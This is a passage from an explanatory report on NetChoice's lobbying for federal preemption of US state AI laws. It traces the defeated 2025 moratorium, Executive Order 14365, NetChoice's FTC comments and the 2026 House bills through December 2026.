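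A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general called the moratorium "neither respectful to states nor responsible public policy". Seventeen Republican governors, including Utah's, asked congressional leaders to remove it. In early June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states wrote to Congress to oppose it. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers' Request to Oppose AI Preemption* counts 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent among them.

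These officials were defending their own powers, much as NetChoice was defending its members' interests. But their opposition is hard to dismiss as partisan, because they were split almost evenly between the parties. The legislators argued that they could respond to deepfake scams and discrimination by algorithms faster than Congress, and that states should experiment while nobody knew which rules worked. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had spent five years at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology".

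Venzke's letter also warned that the moratorium would weaken state protections against discrimination in housing, credit, education and employment. Child-safety groups feared it would endanger state laws on chatbots, social media and sexual images of children, even after the Senate's drafters had tried to exempt those laws.

### Would general laws have survived?

Supporters replied that the states would keep most of the tools they needed. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025), Thierer listed laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products, as well as the common law. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors new technology, thought courts could easily apply the test, which would block a law if it singled out AI. The libertarian Cato Institute argues that existing law covers many of the frauds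 and forms of discrimination that people fear from AI.

Venzke read the same House text differently. He pointed out that it covered any law "otherwise regulating" AI, and that a law can regulate something without singling it out, as a speed limit regulates trucks. The exemption for general laws should have solved this, but the drafters' stray "and" made it nearly impossible to satisfy. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports noted that the exemption also required a law to treat AI like other systems with "comparable functions", which may not exist for realistic deepfakes or software that screens thousands of job applicants.

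The two sides disagreed partly because supporters relied on the drafters' intent, while opponents relied on the bill's text. A court might still have reached the supporters' result, because judges often presume that Congress did not intend to displace state law. The R Street Institute mentioned this presumption as a reason to expect a narrow interpretation.

Thierer and the legislators also disagreed about whether general laws are enough. Utah's AI act sets disclosure rules and clarifies that fraud committed with AI is still fraud. If the moratorium's supporters were right about its exemptions, Utah could still have sued a company that used a chatbot to cheat someone, but it could not have enforced the duty to disclose. Thierer thought acting against the harm was enough and saw rules aimed at AI itself as an obstacle to interstate business. The legislators wanted such rules in order to prevent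 the harm.

The term "generally applicable" also has no settled meaning here. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found no court decision that does much to clarify it. His example of the ambiguity is Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which forbids copying an artist's voice without permission, whatever technology is used. The act covers more than AI, but Tennessee passed it because AI had made such copying easy.

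Blackburn, who represents Tennessee, wanted to protect the state's ELVIS Act, so her compromise with Cruz listed child safety, sexual abuse material and the use of a person's voice or likeness as subjects that states could still regulate. But it exempted such laws only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that this condition probably applied to the whole list, partly because of where the drafters put a comma. Since nearly all the burden of the ELVIS Act falls on AI companies, the act would probably not have qualified for the exemption.

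Thierer read the clause differently and predicted that states would stretch the exemption to regulate AI under another name. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that Chilson also thought the new wording made Blackburn's laws safer. Blackburn herself withdrew from the deal about a day after making it, saying the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

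## How did NetChoice respond to the defeat, and what has it supported since?

NetChoice appears to have made no public comment on the moratorium's defeat. It has since backed an executive order, a White House framework and a House bill with the same aim, and by 2026 it wanted Congress to replace state AI laws with federal rules.

### How the five-year compromise collapsed

On June 29, 2025, Blackburn dropped her plan to strip the moratorium from the bill, in return for the five-year limit and exemptions she had negotiated with Cruz, Axios reported. She said she looked forward to working with him to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal privacy law.

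Other opponents were not satisfied. Cantwell thought the provision gave AI and social media companies new protection from lawsuits, and called it "Section 230 on steroids", as quoted in IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee predicted that companies would challenge nearly every state law on child safety or privacy as too burdensome. They also feared the provision would endanger thousands of pending lawsuits over social media algorithms.

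On Monday, Cantwell and Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced an amendment to remove the whole provision. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in sponsoring the amendment, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. She set a condition that became important a year later, saying that until Congress passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

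The Senate voted to strike the moratorium after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1. Cruz withdrew the compromise and voted to remove his own provision (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed Trump's broader bill, cast the only vote to keep it. Cruz said that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He blamed China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader, among others, but did not mention the Republican governors and attorneys general who had opposed the moratorium.

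Not all of the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium opposed the idea. By the time of the vote, Cruz was urging his colleagues to remove the provision, so its supporters had little reason to go on record for it. Nobody knows how the Senate would have voted on the compromise if Blackburn had stood by it.

### NetChoice's silence

By August 1, NetChoice's *Media Hits and Press Statements* had nothing on the compromise or the vote, and no press report seems to have quoted NetChoice on either. In June, NetChoice had asked senators to keep the "temporary pause". The next item in its *Press Statements*, on July 8, was an attack on a bill about app stores. Several items about its lawsuits followed, then one about its signing of a White House pledge on AI education.

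NetChoice may have given senators its opinion in private. TechNet, an association of technology executives, publicly applauded the compromise, but that doesn't show what NetChoice thought. It is unknown whether NetChoice would have accepted an exemption for state child-safety laws, which it often challenges in court.

### The AI Action Plan, the defense bill and Executive Order 14365

On July 23, 2025, Trump published an AI Action Plan, and NetChoice praised its "regulatory humility" the same day. In October NetChoice (2025) told the White House science office that it "wholeheartedly" applauded the plan, which it contrasted with the European Union's "stifling, paranoid AI Act". The plan set out what the administration wanted, but only Congress or the courts could remove a state law.

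That autumn, House Republicans considered reviving preemption through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" on November 18, while state attorneys general and more than 270 state lawmakers objected, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the "best place" for the measure. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blames the failure on Scalise and Cruz, who had twice pushed for preemption without a meaningful federal standard to replace state law. No known statement or letter connects NetChoice with the defense bill, though the group may well have favored the attempt.

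Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered a problem. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving BEAD's non-deployment funds, which are for purposes other than building networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This restriction revived part of the funding threat in Cruz's first draft.

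NetChoice applauded the order that day and called the federal government "the appropriate regulator" for AI tools sold across state lines. It also repeated its warning about a patchwork of state laws.

Six months later the order had achieved little. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and the White House gave no sign of having sued a state or withheld money, according to the Associated Press story *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026). The story does not mention that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 AI law in April 2026. That may be because the suit was brought by Elon Musk's company xAI, a NetChoice member.

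### Two coalition letters

In early 2026 Amy Bos signed two coalition letters to Congress on NetChoice's behalf.

The first is Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (January 28, 2026). Its 43 signers, mostly conservative and free-market groups, included CCIA, the Consumer Technology Association and Adam Thierer. They asked for a "targeted" federal approach that "temporarily preempts certain state laws" specific to AI while Congress worked on a national framework.

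The House moratorium would have covered almost every civil rule on AI for ten years. The January signers wanted to displace only "certain" laws and did not tie their request to broadband money. They also wrote of "hundreds" of state bills, a more careful figure than NetChoice's own in 2025. But they did not say which laws they wanted displaced or for how long, so Congress could have met the request with a narrow three-year bill or with something close to the old moratorium.

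The signers also complained that a few states could in effect set rules for the whole country. The objection is fair, since people in Utah do not elect California's legislature, but it fits poorly with the complaint about 50 different sets of rules.

One of the signers was Stop Child Predators, apparently the same group that NetChoice had funded in 2023. That grant came more than two years before the letter and does not show that NetChoice paid for the signature.

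On March 20, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In the second letter, dated March 24 and published by Independent Women (2026), NetChoice and the other signers urged Congress to "adopt the President's national AI framework". They wanted a lasting federal standard, which the 2025 moratorium had lacked, and did not ask for a pause. They also accepted "an important role for the states" in protecting children and consumers and preventing fraud.

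NetChoice gave up little with that concession, because its lawsuits against state child-safety laws rest mainly on First Amendment free-speech grounds. It could keep suing even if Congress left those laws in place.

### Why NetChoice told the FTC that guidance was not enough

Executive Order 14365 also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the ban on deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The theory is that a company deceives its customers if a state forces it to make its model less truthful, so the federal ban overrides the state law. The FTC published a draft policy statement on July 1, 2026.

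In comments dated July 31, NetChoice (2026) welcomed the effort but argued that the statement could not do what Trump had ordered. Patrick Hedger, who signed the comments, first argued that only actual law can displace state law, and that a policy statement just describes how an agency plans to use its discretion. The FTC had not put the draft through the formal procedure for making regulations, so the draft would not bind courts, companies or even the FTC.

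Hedger then considered whether Section 5 itself could override the state laws. Section 5 has no preemption clause, so the FTC would have to persuade a court that a conflict was implied. Judges would not have to defer to the FTC's opinion. Hedger cited *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to agencies.

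Relying on the statement would therefore be dangerous for a company. If it stopped following a Colorado rule because the FTC considered the rule preempted, Colorado's attorney general could still sue, and the statement would be no defense. But if the company kept following the rule, the FTC might accuse it of deception.

Hedger also pointed out that the Justice Department had challenged Colorado's law under the First and Fourteenth Amendments and had not argued preemption. This is weaker evidence, because the department filed its complaint in April, more than two months before the FTC published its draft, and lawyers can leave out an argument for tactical reasons.

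The rest of the legal argument is strong. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has fought federal preemption since December 2025, also argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). NetChoice applauded the executive order in December, but by July it was telling the FTC that one of the order's main tools would not work.

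#### The request for an express statute

Hedger proposed that the FTC instead use its power under Section 6(f) of the FTC Act to report to Congress and recommend legislation. He wanted a report that identified conflicting state requirements, documented what they cost developers and proposed a national standard. He also wanted it to recommend an express preemption clause specifying which state laws the federal law would displace. Courts could then apply the clause without having to infer a conflict between state and federal law.

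Hedger thought such a standard would be "immune" to the draft's constitutional and procedural weaknesses. That is too optimistic, because lawyers disagreed about which state laws the 2025 moratorium covered even though it was express. The proposed report would, however, supply the examples and cost figures that NetChoice's case lacked in 2025.

#### Protection in the meantime

Hedger wanted companies that obeyed a state law in good faith, and told users so, to have a safe harbor from FTC penalties until Congress acted. He reasoned that consumers expect companies to obey the law, so a company that does so openly is not deceiving anyone.

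This is sensible protection for a company caught between two regulators, but it undercuts the executive order. The FTC's case for preemption depends on the idea that some state laws force companies to deceive. If a company that openly obeys such a law does not deceive anyone, the law does not conflict with Section 5, and the FTC's case gives no basis for preempting it.

Hedger also asked for public lists of conflicting state laws, so that small developers would not become test cases, and for a promise not to penalize past conduct. He wanted a second safe harbor to cover safety measures. The draft excused a model's unintended errors, but a company might still be held responsible for deliberately making its model refuse a request, such as one for help with a cyberattack. Hedger argued that users expect such refusals. He added that many questions have no single accurate answer, and that the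 First Amendment limits the FTC's power over AI outputs as much as it limits the states'. He warned that the federal government could otherwise become "a 51st jurisdiction" with its own demands.

NetChoice appeals to "little tech", but another of its requests would favor large developers, such as its members Google, Meta and xAI, over the small companies that build on their models. Hedger gave the example of a startup that builds a customer service assistant on a large laboratory's model. He reasonably argued that the startup should make any disclosure to the public, since the laboratory may not know that the assistant exists.

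### The bipartisan House draft

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which gave NetChoice a concrete bill to respond to. The draft's three-year ban applied to state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, so states could still have regulated many uses of AI.

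Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft contained federal rules. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to disclose how they handled catastrophic risks, publish safety reports before releasing new models, and report accidents. They would also have faced audits by federally licensed organizations and penalties of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

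NetChoice called the draft "a great start" the same day. Hedger praised the federal standard and the draft's decision to punish people who misuse AI instead of holding developers liable. He objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing requirements that he said could expose "entrepreneurs' trade secrets". But the audits applied only to developers above the $500 million threshold, and few people would consider those companies entrepreneurs in need of protection.

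NetChoice was accepting much less than it had supported in May 2025. The ban was shorter and covered mainly companies that develop models, so a startup using AI to screen job applicants would still have had to follow each state's hiring rules. But Congress would have written some rules of its own, which NetChoice had been requesting since its first statement.

The draft drew opposition from both parties. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", and the leaders of two unions gave the draft a "hard no". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, objected that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

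### The White House offer

Four days after the House draft, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was negotiating a deal in which Congress would displace some state AI laws and the White House would support bills on child safety and deepfakes in exchange. Blackburn led the talks, and the terms resembled the condition she had set when she abandoned Cruz's compromise a year earlier.

*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal to preempt state AI laws for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would restrict unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* adds that the package could include the App Store Accountability Act.

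This would have been awkward for NetChoice, which wanted preemption but has fought age-verification laws in several states and funded a group that opposed the Kids Online Safety Act. In November 2026, its website still listed a campaign against the App Store Accountability Act.

NetChoice appears to have taken no public position on the trade. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which had signed both 2026 coalition letters, opposed it. On June 17 it led a group of organizations that urged the Senate Commerce Committee not to tie an AI bill to the child-safety measures (Taxpayers Protection Alliance, *Coalition Warns KOSA and ASAA Would Endanger Privacy and Enable Censorship*, 2026). The announcement does not name the other organizations, so it is not evidence of NetChoice's view.

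Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported that Blackburn was still working on the deal at the end of June. The House passed its own child-safety package, the KIDS Act, 267 to 117 on June 29. But *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, reported that the two chambers disagreed about which child-safety bill to pass and that the House package was unlikely to become law.

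### Federal preemption in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general law displacing state AI laws. The closest attempt is the FRONTIER Act, a smaller bill that Obernolte and Trahan took from their draft and introduced on July 23 (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action since the House sent it to committee that day. NetChoice's July 31 comments to the FTC did not mention the bill.

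On November 19 Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reported. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep or pass more protective laws. Developers could therefore still face different rules in different states, which NetChoice has campaigned against since May 2025. Trahan has not yet released the full revised text.

The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterm elections will leave the patchwork of state AI laws in place but could lead to a federal standard.
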